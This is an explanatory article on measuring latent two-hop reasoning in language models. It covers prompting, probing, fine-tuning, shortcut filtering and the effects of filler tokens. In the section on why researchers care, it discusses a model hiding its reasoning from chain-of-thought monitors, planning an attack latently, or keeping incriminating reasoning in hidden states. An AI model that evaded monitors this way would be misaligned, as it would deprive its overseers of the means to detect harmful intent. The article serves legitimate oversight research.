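# Measuring latent two-hop reasoning in language models: prompting, probing and fine-tuning

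## Two-hop questions and three ways to test them

A two-hop question is a question answered by chaining two facts. A common example in language model research is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The answer, Yoko Ono, follows from two single-hop facts: the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the middle answer that links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the final answer.

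A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" in two ways. It can write out intermediate steps first ("The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono"), which is called a chain of thought (CoT). Or it may have to reply with only the name (no-CoT), so any combining of facts must happen inside the network, as latent reasoning. Models that can state both facts separately and answer correctly with a CoT still often get the question wrong without one. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use this gap as a test case for how much a model can work out without writing anything down.

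### The question as a composition of relations

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a fact as a triplet (e, r, e′), where the relation r links the entity e to the entity e′. They then treat the relation as a function, r(e) = e′. A function has one output, so they keep to cases where e′ is the only or the best-known answer. (Lennon married twice, so the Imagine question relies on "best-known".) In this notation e1 is the song, r1 is "performer", e2 is John Lennon, r2 is "spouse" and e3 is Yoko Ono. The two facts are r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the question asks for their composition:

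r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The prompts "The spouse of John Lennon is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" have the same correct completion and differ only in that the second replaces the name with a description. If a model completes the first correctly but fails on the second, it either failed to work out whom the description refers to or failed to use the result.

The formula describes the question, but a network may compute the answer another way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, point out that a model might encode the composed relation "spouse of the performer of" as a single unit. It might also have memorised a direct link from e1 to e3. A method that reaches the right answer without using the bridge entity is called a shortcut.

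### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give a compact account of how one runs. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

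x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from the layer's attention component, which collects information from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. The term m comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Many researchers regard MLPs as a main store of factual knowledge. Only attention moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. In the no-CoT condition, the model has to produce the first token of the answer in a single forward pass over the question.

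Geva and colleagues describe three steps by which a model completes a single-fact prompt such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". Early MLPs add many attributes of Lennon to the hidden state at the last token of his name. Information about the relation, "spouse", moves to the final token of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched hidden state.

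A two-hop question needs this kind of lookup twice. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) outlines the process for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The early layers resolve "the performer of Imagine" at the token "Imagine", whose hidden state comes to encode John Lennon. The hidden states of "spouse" and "performer" can't hold anything about the song, because a token can't attend to tokens that come after it. The middle layers then carry the information about Lennon to the final token, where the later layers look up his spouse.

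Liu and colleagues call this layer-by-layer picture the hop-aligned hypothesis and dispute that it holds generally, particularly for questions with more than two hops. It is safest to read it as what a model must do if it reaches its answer by first identifying Lennon.

### Why the spouse lookup must come later

Under the update rule above, a hidden state after layer ℓ depends only on hidden states after layer ℓ−1, at the same token or earlier ones. Suppose, as Balesni and colleagues do, that a model stores the performer fact in its 20th layer and the spouse fact in its 10th. The model first represents Lennon in a hidden state after layer 20, when layer 10 has already processed that token and can no longer look up his spouse. The model can't use the stored spouse fact at a later token either, because attention can carry information from layer 20 only to layer 21 and above.

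The direct question about Lennon avoids this problem because his name is in the input, so every layer can process it. In the two-hop question, a representation of him forms only partway through the layers, after some or all of the early layers that would normally add information about him have run. Biran and colleagues suggest that models may fail because the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second lookup.

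If a model stored each fact once, in a randomly chosen layer, the performer fact would come before the spouse fact, as it needs to, about half the time. Balesni and colleagues infer that bad ordering alone would leave accuracy at around 50%. They regard this as a lower bound, since a model may store some facts more than once. With two independently placed copies of each fact, the order fails only if both copies of the performer fact lie above both copies of the spouse fact, which happens in one of six arrangements. Accuracy far below 50% would therefore suggest another obstacle.

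Writing down the bridge entity removes the constraint. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the next forward pass takes in the name at the bottom layer and processes it through the whole stack, so it no longer matters where the model stores the spouse fact. More generally, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) state in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a formal limit on how many sequential steps can run between one written token and the next.

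These limits apply to the standard design, and other designs relax them. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds the top layer's hidden state back in at the bottom with the next token, so Lennon could reach the early layers without appearing in the text. Recurrent depth runs the same layers several times in one pass, which would let layer 10 use Lennon on a second run. *Caution*, an opinion column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, relays reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, uses recurrent depth. Any extra depth seems modest, since *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

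### Why researchers care

Researchers are interested in latent reasoning mainly because it affects oversight. If a model writes out its reasoning, a person or an automated monitor can read the chain of thought (CoT) and flag an intention to do harm. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. It may tend to think out loud, and training could weaken that tendency. Or it may be unable to do the task otherwise, in which case it cannot hide all of its reasoning and still do the task.

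Two-hop questions bear on the second reason, necessity, because they are about the smallest task with an intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models had to write out even two steps, the much longer reasoning behind a serious attack would probably have to appear in the CoT as well. If a model can answer two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step, that is much weaker evidence that it could plan an attack the same way, because fitting two lookups into one forward pass is far easier than fitting a plan with fifty steps.

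Even the strong direction is open to objections. Balesni and colleagues concede that trivia may be a poor stand-in for dangerous reasoning, where the relevant facts could already be in the prompt, or be more prominent inside the model than the name of a singer's wife. Even when a model needs a CoT, the CoT may not record all of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that a CoT can contain the harmless-looking part while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states.

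Yang and colleagues care about two-hop reasoning for a different reason, which is that it affects how engineers can edit a model's knowledge. Suppose an engineer changes a model's stored fact about Lennon's spouse. If the model composes facts, its answer to the Imagine question should change too. If it has memorised that answer separately, the old answer remains, and engineers would have to find and edit each such derived fact.

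### Three measurements

The most direct test is to ask the model a two-hop question and score its answer. Researchers first ask the two single-hop questions, because if a model never learned who performed "Imagine", its two-hop answer is no evidence about whether it can compose facts. They then ask the two-hop question and instruct the model to give only the answer. Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly without CoT, among those for which it answered both single-hop questions correctly. This method measures the behaviour that people ultimately care about, and it works on models that outsiders can reach only through a chat interface. But it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Plenty of text mentions Yoko Ono alongside "Imagine", so a model could produce her name from that association without using the fact that Lennon performed the song.

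Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states while it processes the question. A probe is any method that reads information out of a hidden state. Applied to the token "Imagine" after each layer, it can indicate whether the model has identified John Lennon, and by which layer. This does not establish that the model uses that information to answer the question, so researchers also alter the computation. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state, for instance with one taken from a question about a different song, and check whether the answer changes to match. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest systems.

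The remaining approach is to control what the model has learned by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues taught models that someone called Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts are invented, the answer could not have appeared in pretraining, the long initial training on general text. If the two facts are also kept in separate fine-tuning documents, Russ and Showing never appear together in training. A variant joins an invented fact to a natural one, meaning a real fact learned in pretraining. For example, the model learns that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Python and is asked who created that language. The drawback of using invented facts is that the training is artificial. Natural facts appear in many wordings and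 settings over a long training run, and a model may store facts from a brief course of fine-tuning differently.

These approaches can give conflicting results on the same model. In the earlier example, with the performer fact in layer 20 and the spouse fact in layer 10, a probe finds Lennon in the hidden states, but the model answers the question incorrectly. Another model that has memorised that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono answers the direct question correctly, though a probe may find no trace of Lennon and patching out his representation would change nothing. A third model might combine real facts well but fail on invented ones, as models often do when both facts are synthetic, and someone who ran only the fine-tuning test would wrongly conclude that it cannot compose facts at all. Balesni and colleagues warn of both spurious success, through memorised answers and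 shortcuts, and spurious failure, through training set-ups unlike those that produce real models.

Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that a single procedure determines a prediction. They suggest that a model may combine several in the same forward pass, from simple word association to real two-step reasoning. In that case, a probe can detect a genuine path through Lennon even if that path contributed very little to the answer "Yoko Ono".

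## Scoring direct answers and ruling out shortcuts

To compute latent composability, researchers ask three questions per item, one for each single-hop fact and one for the chain, and score the chain only where the model got both facts right:

latent composability = N(both single-hop questions and the two-hop question right) / N(both single-hop questions right)

If the model answers the two-hop question correctly but misses one of the facts, the item drops out of both counts.

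### A worked example

Liu and colleagues ran two open models on *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions that Zhong, Wu and colleagues built to test edits to a model's stored knowledge. On two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts, Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) answered 609 of 1,029 correctly, or 59%. The older GPT-J answered 233 of 531 correctly, or 44%. Scores for longer chains can be calculated the same way, using only questions for which the model could recall every fact.

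| Model | Hops | Facts known, chain right | Facts known, chain wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 44% |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 366 | 27% |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 41% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure latent reasoning. Liu and colleagues report using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token), but their paper doesn't include the wording of the question prompt or any confirmation that the models had to answer immediately. If Llama sometimes wrote out the bridge entity first, the 59% figure overstates what it can do in a single forward pass.

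The two models' scores are also less comparable than they appear. Llama's score covers 1,029 questions and GPT-J's covers 531, because the set of questions depends on which facts each model knows. A model that knows more will usually be scored on more obscure questions.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends on how it is tested. *MQuAKE* excluded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall, so GPT-J should know all the facts that remain. Yet of the 1,093 two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues sorted for GPT-J, they count 562 where it missed the chain and at least one of the facts. The most likely reason is the prompt, since *MQuAKE* showed GPT-J eight worked examples for each relation before testing its recall. A stricter test of the single facts keeps only the ones a model knows best, which probably inflates its composability score.

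### The compositionality gap

Many papers instead report the compositionality gap, which is one minus latent composability. On the two-hop questions above, the gap is 41% for Llama 3 8B and 56% for GPT-J. The denominator is worth checking, because some definitions of the gap can be read as a share of all questions asked. On that reading, Llama's gap would be 32%, or 420 of the 1,330 two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues sorted for it.

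*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits the formal definition to Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has 8,693 questions. Each links a celebrity to a country or year, then links that country or year to a third item, such as the country's calling code or the year's Masters golf champion. Balesni and colleagues summarise the finding as a significant gap across multiple models.

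The gap persists in newer and much larger models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task and then a new input, with no instruction to reason. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion Llama and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one.

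Those percentages pool four tasks, and only two are chains of facts. One goes from a park to its country to the capital, and the other from a book to its author to the author's birth year. The other two tasks are translating a word's antonym into Spanish and doubling the sum of a number and 100. The gap varies widely between tasks. When Khandelwal and Pavlick ran the 3-billion-parameter Llama on their full range of tasks, it went from 20% on the easiest to 100% on the hardest.

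### Right answers without the bridge entity

Latent composability counts a correct answer as a success even when the model reached it by a shortcut. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" only for cases where the model answers the two-hop question correctly but gets one of the underlying facts wrong. The score already excludes those cases, so shortcuts inflate it only on questions where the model knows both facts.

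The simplest shortcut is a memorised answer. A shortcut can also exist when the first and last entities often appear in the same text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a subject-object shortcut. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, where she is also from, so a model could reach that answer from her name alone.

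A model may also produce an answer from the relation alone, without using the subject. After "the country of", "United States" has a good chance of being correct whoever the question is about. Yang and colleagues call this a relation-object shortcut.

Other questions have a bridge entity so obvious that they really involve only one hop. For example, a question might ask for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, but the university's name already reveals the country. "Washington" probably also appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in plenty of text, so the model may not need the country at all.

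*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, separates factual shortcuts like these from structural heuristics, where a model exploits the form of a problem. In arithmetic, for example, a model might treat operations as if their order never mattered. Two-hop trivia does little to rule out that kind of shortcut either. A model that ignored the order of "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" would still answer Yoko Ono, because the two relations make sense in only one order.

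To check how exposed Compositional Celebrities is to subject-object shortcuts, Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, an open training corpus of over four billion documents, for texts containing both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one such text for 85% of the questions. Press and colleagues had tried to write questions unlikely to appear in training data, but they relied on their judgement of what people write and did not count co-occurrences.

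The 85% measures exposure, though, not how often models use shortcuts. One document in four billion may have no effect on what a model learns. The categories with a 100% hit rate include those asking for a country's latitude or longitude as a rounded number, and a short number will appear in the same document as almost any celebrity. By contrast, only about a fifth of the questions asking for a country's name in Urdu are exposed.

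### Building a test set without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues, the same five researchers who introduced the function notation for two-hop questions, later made the most thorough attempt so far to rule out shortcuts. They require that the model combine facts it has learned without writing the bridge entity, and that it be unable to get the answer from only part of the question. They try to meet the second requirement mostly by excluding certain questions from their dataset, SOCRATES.

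They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and joined them in pairs through four kinds of bridge entity: countries, cities, universities and years. They looked for facts that are well known separately but rarely mentioned together. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year the musician Ryan Cayabyab was born. The answer is Linus Pauling, who won in 1954, and few texts are likely to name both men.

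Many natural questions are excluded at this stage. The team avoided relations whose answers change over time, such as a person's spouse, which rules out the Imagine question. They also avoided chains whose first and last items are already closely associated, such as a novel, its main character and that character's creator. They dropped questions about which country hosted an event in someone's birth year if the host was also that person's country of birth or citizenship, which removes the Johansson question.

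To filter out questions with obvious bridge entities, they gave two other language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, only the name of a person or university and asked them to guess the country. They dropped the question if either model guessed correctly. This filter removes questions about the University of Washington but keeps those about the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

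The co-occurrence filter then cut the remaining items from about 100,000 to about 32,000. It removed a question if even one document contained both a listed name of the first entity and a listed name of the answer. Companies keep the training data of most models private, so the team searched a proxy made of six public training corpora, with roughly 4.8 billion unique documents. The filter is stricter than necessary in one respect, because models usually train on pieces of a document, and two names far apart in a long document may never appear in the same piece.

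Questions with a year as the bridge entity passed the filter far more often than the rest, so the team removed some of them. Of the 7,232 items in the final set, 6,975 still have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country.

### Testing for guesses

A model can still guess the answer to a carefully chosen question, so Yang and colleagues added a check at scoring time, which they took from Biran and colleagues. They also ask two versions of the question with information removed. One leaves out the first entity ("In the person's year of birth, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to") and the other leaves out the whole description of the bridge entity ("In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to"). If the model answers both the full question and either shortened version correctly, they don't count the item.

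For example, Turid Balke was born in 1921, and Albert Einstein won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that knew both facts answered "Albert Einstein" to the full question, but it gave the same answer when the prompt mentioned neither Balke nor 1921, because Einstein is the physicist it names by default.

This check can only remove successes. Suppose a model can recall both facts for 100 questions and answers 50 of them correctly, and it also answers a stripped version of 10 of those 50 correctly. Removing those 10 questions lowers the score from 50% to 40/90, or 44%. Some of the 10 may have been real two-step answers that matched the model's default guess, so the method tends to underestimate two-hop reasoning.

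Yang and colleagues also checked that the models answered directly. Instruction-tuned models tend to explain their answers, so the team phrased each item as a blank to fill and told the model to write only what goes in it. Some models still wrote out their reasoning, for instance by naming India before naming its anthem, and others listed several candidates as if writing a multiple-choice test. The team excluded both kinds of response.

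### Countries and years

The team tested 41 models from nine families. These included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models available in 2024, and open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Overall scores were very low, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%.

Split by bridge entity, the picture changes completely:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
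|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A model that knows the Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach" might name the anthem of the university's country without first stating the country. Models usually fail when the linking fact is a year. In one example, a model knew that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1946, but it answered Albert Camus when asked who won the prize in the university's founding year.

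The overall figure of about 8% therefore mostly reflects the makeup of the dataset, in which 96% of the questions ask for a year. With equal numbers of usable country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Yang and colleagues make the same point and recommend reporting results separately for each type. Any single percentage for how well a model composes facts depends on which questions were chosen.

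The country result is based on only 166 questions at most. With that many questions, the sampling error on GPT-4o's 84.5% would be five or six percentage points, far too small to explain the difference from 5.7%.

Nobody has established why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that facts about countries may be combined more often in pretraining data, so models learn to combine them. This would fit with studies in which fine-tuning on combined facts improved two-hop answers. If the hypothesis is right, models acquire less a general ability to chain facts than one specific to the kinds of entity whose facts are often chained in text.

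To see how much the precautions mattered, the team built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but none of the filtering, and scored it without excluding guesses or written-out reasoning. Averaged across models, latent composability was about three times higher on this dataset. Shortcuts can plainly inflate a score, but their share of the difference is unknown because the comparison changed the questions and the scoring rules together. The higher score includes some answers where the model had written the bridge entity first, and some real compositions that the guessing check would have excluded. *Opening the Black Box* therefore goes a little far in taking the result as a sign that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory.

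*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) filters less strictly. It removes a chain if Wikidata directly links two of its non-neighbouring entities or if one entity's name contains a later entity's name, but it doesn't check which names appear together in text. Its scores of 37–64% on two-hop questions for recent open models therefore aren't comparable with the 8%.

### What the filter cannot exclude

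Outsiders cannot show that two names never appeared together in a closed model's training data. The company may have trained on licensed books, private web crawls or transcripts that none of the six public corpora contain. String matching also misses text that refers to someone by a nickname or a pronoun.

Yang and colleagues tested the weak point on country questions, where models succeeded often enough to need an explanation. They added a filter based on Google Search, which by their estimate covers about 400 billion documents, and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together anywhere. For the five models with enough questions left to score, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% relative to its earlier value. This is good evidence that ordinary web pages don't account for the country result.

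It is weaker evidence about text that never reached the web. A developer could generate training documents from a database such as Wikidata, and those might state the combined facts outright. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because such training would have raised direct-answer scores in every category, and the scores are low. This argument holds for questions involving years, but it is weaker for those involving countries, where scores are not low and a developer could have generated more text than about the birth years of minor celebrities.

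The obvious-bridge filter has a similar limit. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku are weaker than the best models tested, and a stronger model may detect hints in a name that these two missed.

OLMo 7B avoids the problem of closed training data because its developers published every training sequence in order, along with 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same sequence. They found 110 such questions where OLMo knew both facts at some point and never seemed to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it began to do so only after it had learned both facts, as one would expect if it were combining the facts to reach the answer. These 13 cases from one small model show that pretraining alone can produce some latent composition, but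 they give little evidence of how much.

### Direct answers against written reasoning

Scores for direct answers are easier to interpret alongside scores for the same questions answered with a chain of thought (CoT). On SOCRATES, GPT-4o went from 7.6% to 92.8% when Yang and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, and there were almost no questions that a model got right directly but wrong with a CoT. The difference in scores between countries and years also largely disappeared. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work through the steps silently, with a hint to identify the bridge entity first, did not help, and it scored 6.1%. In 96% of the cases where Claude failed with a CoT, it had written the wrong bridge entity.

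Balesni and colleagues made the comparison on a broader range of real entities. They sampled questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" from a dataset of 71,569 compiled by Biran and colleagues, using 1,500 for each of 19 models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They asked for a single noun phrase without any reasoning in one condition and a step-by-step answer in the other, and GPT-4o graded the responses. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, because users can't always switch off their chain of thought, and counted only questions where the model knew both facts.

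Models did better with a CoT than without, and the difference seemed to narrow as models grew. Balesni and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with the first entity or the first relation missing, which addresses guessing from the relation. The narrowing still calls for caution, because they did not check whether the first entity and the answer appear together in training data, and they warn that models may have memorised some answers.

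Memorised answers would raise the no-CoT score more than the CoT score, which has less room to rise, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. But bigger models tend to memorise more, so a gap that narrows with size could reflect either better reasoning or just better memory. On SOCRATES, which excludes most of the memorisable questions, size helped much less. On questions where both models in a pair knew the facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. These small differences don't show which explanation is right, because nearly all of those questions link their two facts through a year, and every model does badly on such questions. Balesni and colleagues concluded that real-world questions could not separate reasoning from memory cleanly enough, so they used invented facts instead.

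## How prompt format changes the score, and what recent models achieve

A shortcut makes a no-CoT score too high, but the score can also be too low, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 17% of a set of two-hop questions correctly when it had to reply immediately after the question. It answered 31% correctly when the numbers from 1 to 300, which were irrelevant to the questions, came between the question and the reply.

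Both scores come from a test that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in January 2026. The numbers from 1 to 300 are filler tokens, which are fixed, contentless tokens placed between the question and the answer. Earlier experiments had found that without special training, models gained nothing from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Greenblatt with showing that the strongest models do benefit without such training.

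### Chaining facts through numbers

One of Greenblatt's questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The bridge entity is a number, which makes it easy to build long chains out of unrelated facts.

Some of his building blocks produce a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. Others go from a number X to the element with atomic number X, the Xth state to join the union, or the winner of a particular Nobel Prize or Oscar for the year 1900 + X. One block of each kind makes a two-hop question. A third hop can add the state's flower or the prizewinner's year of birth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, correctly answered a question that goes from Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37) to the 37th state (Nebraska) to its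 flower (the goldenrod). If the third hop gives another number, such as how many counties a state has, that number can feed a further hop.

Numbers also make shortcuts less likely, since few writers have reason to connect Tesla with radon. Greenblatt relied on this instead of searching training data for texts that mention both a question's subject and its answer, as Yang and colleagues did for SOCRATES. He did try to leave out descriptions that a model can process as easily as a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often used for Andrew Johnson that a question about this president's birthday has, in effect, one hop.

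To keep lucky guesses rare, he chose templates with so many possible answers that a model that always gave the most likely one would score under 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be decent at guessing, scored very low on the two-hop questions.

Greenblatt ran two further checks on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so it knew nearly all the facts. When allowed to reason before answering, it got 96.8% of the chained questions right, and over 95% at every chain length. Its remaining errors seemed to be real mistakes rather than the result of faulty questions. So when Opus 4.5 fails without a CoT, it is almost always because it failed to combine facts it knows.

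He did not report the same checks for the other models. His scores measure plain accuracy, not latent composability, so a wrong answer counts as a failure even if the model never knew one of the facts. This matters little for the strongest models but may explain some of the failures of older ones.

### Scores on two, three and four hops

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
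|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Guessing can score up to 5%, so Opus 4's three-hop scores are hardly evidence that it can do three hops, while Gemini's score of 34% clearly shows that it can. Opus 4 also outscored its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models weren't always better.

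Gemini's result looks more impressive next to SOCRATES, where Yang and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 scored only about 5% when the bridge entity was a year. The intermediate answers in Greenblatt's chains are numbers, and many chains end by asking who won a prize in a given year, as did the SOCRATES questions that models nearly always failed. The two datasets differ in too many ways to give a rate of progress, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a rise from about 5% to 46% without filler.

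Scores still depend heavily on the choice of questions. Greenblatt made a version of the two-hop set with better-known facts by keeping only the questions about elements and the order of states. Opus 4's score with filler was 52% on this version, up from 31% on the original, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. His tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the new version left out the questions about awards. The new version also changed the worked examples in the prompt, which may have affected Gemini's score too.

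In the most recent measurement on natural facts, from October 2026, Detkov and colleagues found a similar drop as chains got longer. The open models they tested scored 37–64% on two hops and 12% or less on four, although they could recall every fact in the chains.

### What filler and repeated questions add

If the answer has to follow the question directly, only the last few tokens can attend to the whole question. Adding 300 filler numbers after the question creates at least 300 more positions that can do so, and every layer processes each of them. The model can use these positions to look up several things in parallel, or to store intermediate results that the final token can attend to.

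Extra positions don't lengthen the path through the network. In a model with 60 layers, information travelling from the question to the answer passes through at most 60 layers, with or without filler. Greenblatt makes the same point in a footnote to an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), and adds that filler can still help with problems that have many sequential steps.

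This limits which failures filler can fix. If a model stores the second fact only in a lower layer than the first, the order is wrong at every position, so adding three hundred positions does not help. On this simple picture, when Gemini answers a question correctly only with filler, it must have failed without filler for some other reason, perhaps because it recalled the first fact too weakly the first time.

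Repeating the question works about as well as filler. In the first copy of the Imagine question, the words "spouse" and "performer" come before the title, so they can't attend to it. In the second copy, they can attend to the entire first copy, including the title. A reader of the December post suggested that repetition in effect lets a model attend forward.

The position of the filler also matters, as one would expect if the model uses the extra tokens for computation. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on two-hop questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler after the question raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler before the question, where the extra tokens can't attend to it, gave no gain. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the filler positions, they found the ordinary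 single-pass computation spread over more tokens, not a hidden version of a written CoT.

Filler might also raise scores because the unusual prompt signals to the model that a correct answer is expected. After a reader suggested this, Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5 with competition maths problems. The model scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with it. With filler, it scored 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain what the filler was for, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as "distractor tokens". When the prompt said there would be filler but included none, the score was 45.8%. The tokens themselves seem to matter, at least for this model on maths. Greenblatt did not report the same control for two-hop questions.

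### A prompt can also lower the score

In Greenblatt's maths tests, neither filler nor repeating the problem helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from 2024. A comparison that gives every model filler therefore shows faster progress than one without filler, though both are valid.

More filler isn't always better either. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 58.7% with the numbers up to 100 as filler, and 55.5% with the numbers up to 1,000. On the same kind of problem, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but reached 68.3% when the problem was repeated ten times, so testing only filler would have suggested that extra tokens hurt Gemini.

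The type of token also matters. For Opus 4.5, dots and lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder Latin) worked about as well as counting. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes multiplication tests in which lists of animals, fruits or colours cut a model's accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers like those in the worked examples. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, but more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced the performance of three of the four models.

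*Expanding Computation Spaces* finds that smaller models tend to gain more, whereas Greenblatt finds no gain in weak models. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement, since a model can improve on multiple choice by picking the right letter more reliably, without recalling or combining anything new.

Putting worked examples before the question, known as few-shot prompting, also affects the score. On questions asking for the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with neither examples nor repeats. Repeating the question five times, still without examples, raised the score to 84.7%, close to the 85.7% it reached with both repeats and ten examples. A test that used neither would therefore have underestimated the model by about 20 points. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats can substitute for examples.

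The prompt can also supply the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron the facts of each chain under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. All three answered every two-hop question correctly, compared with 37–64% when they had to recall the facts. With the facts in the prompt, attention can match one name to the next at many layers, so it no longer matters which layer stores which fact. The large difference suggests that models have more trouble retrieving a second fact from their weights than following the link between two facts.

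Some models still have trouble following links, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on what may be the simplest possible version of the task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each of three other people with one of them born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the guessing rate of one in three. Larger models also have trouble when the links form a network instead of a chain. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the three models that Detkov and colleagues highlight named a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away 9–40% of the time.

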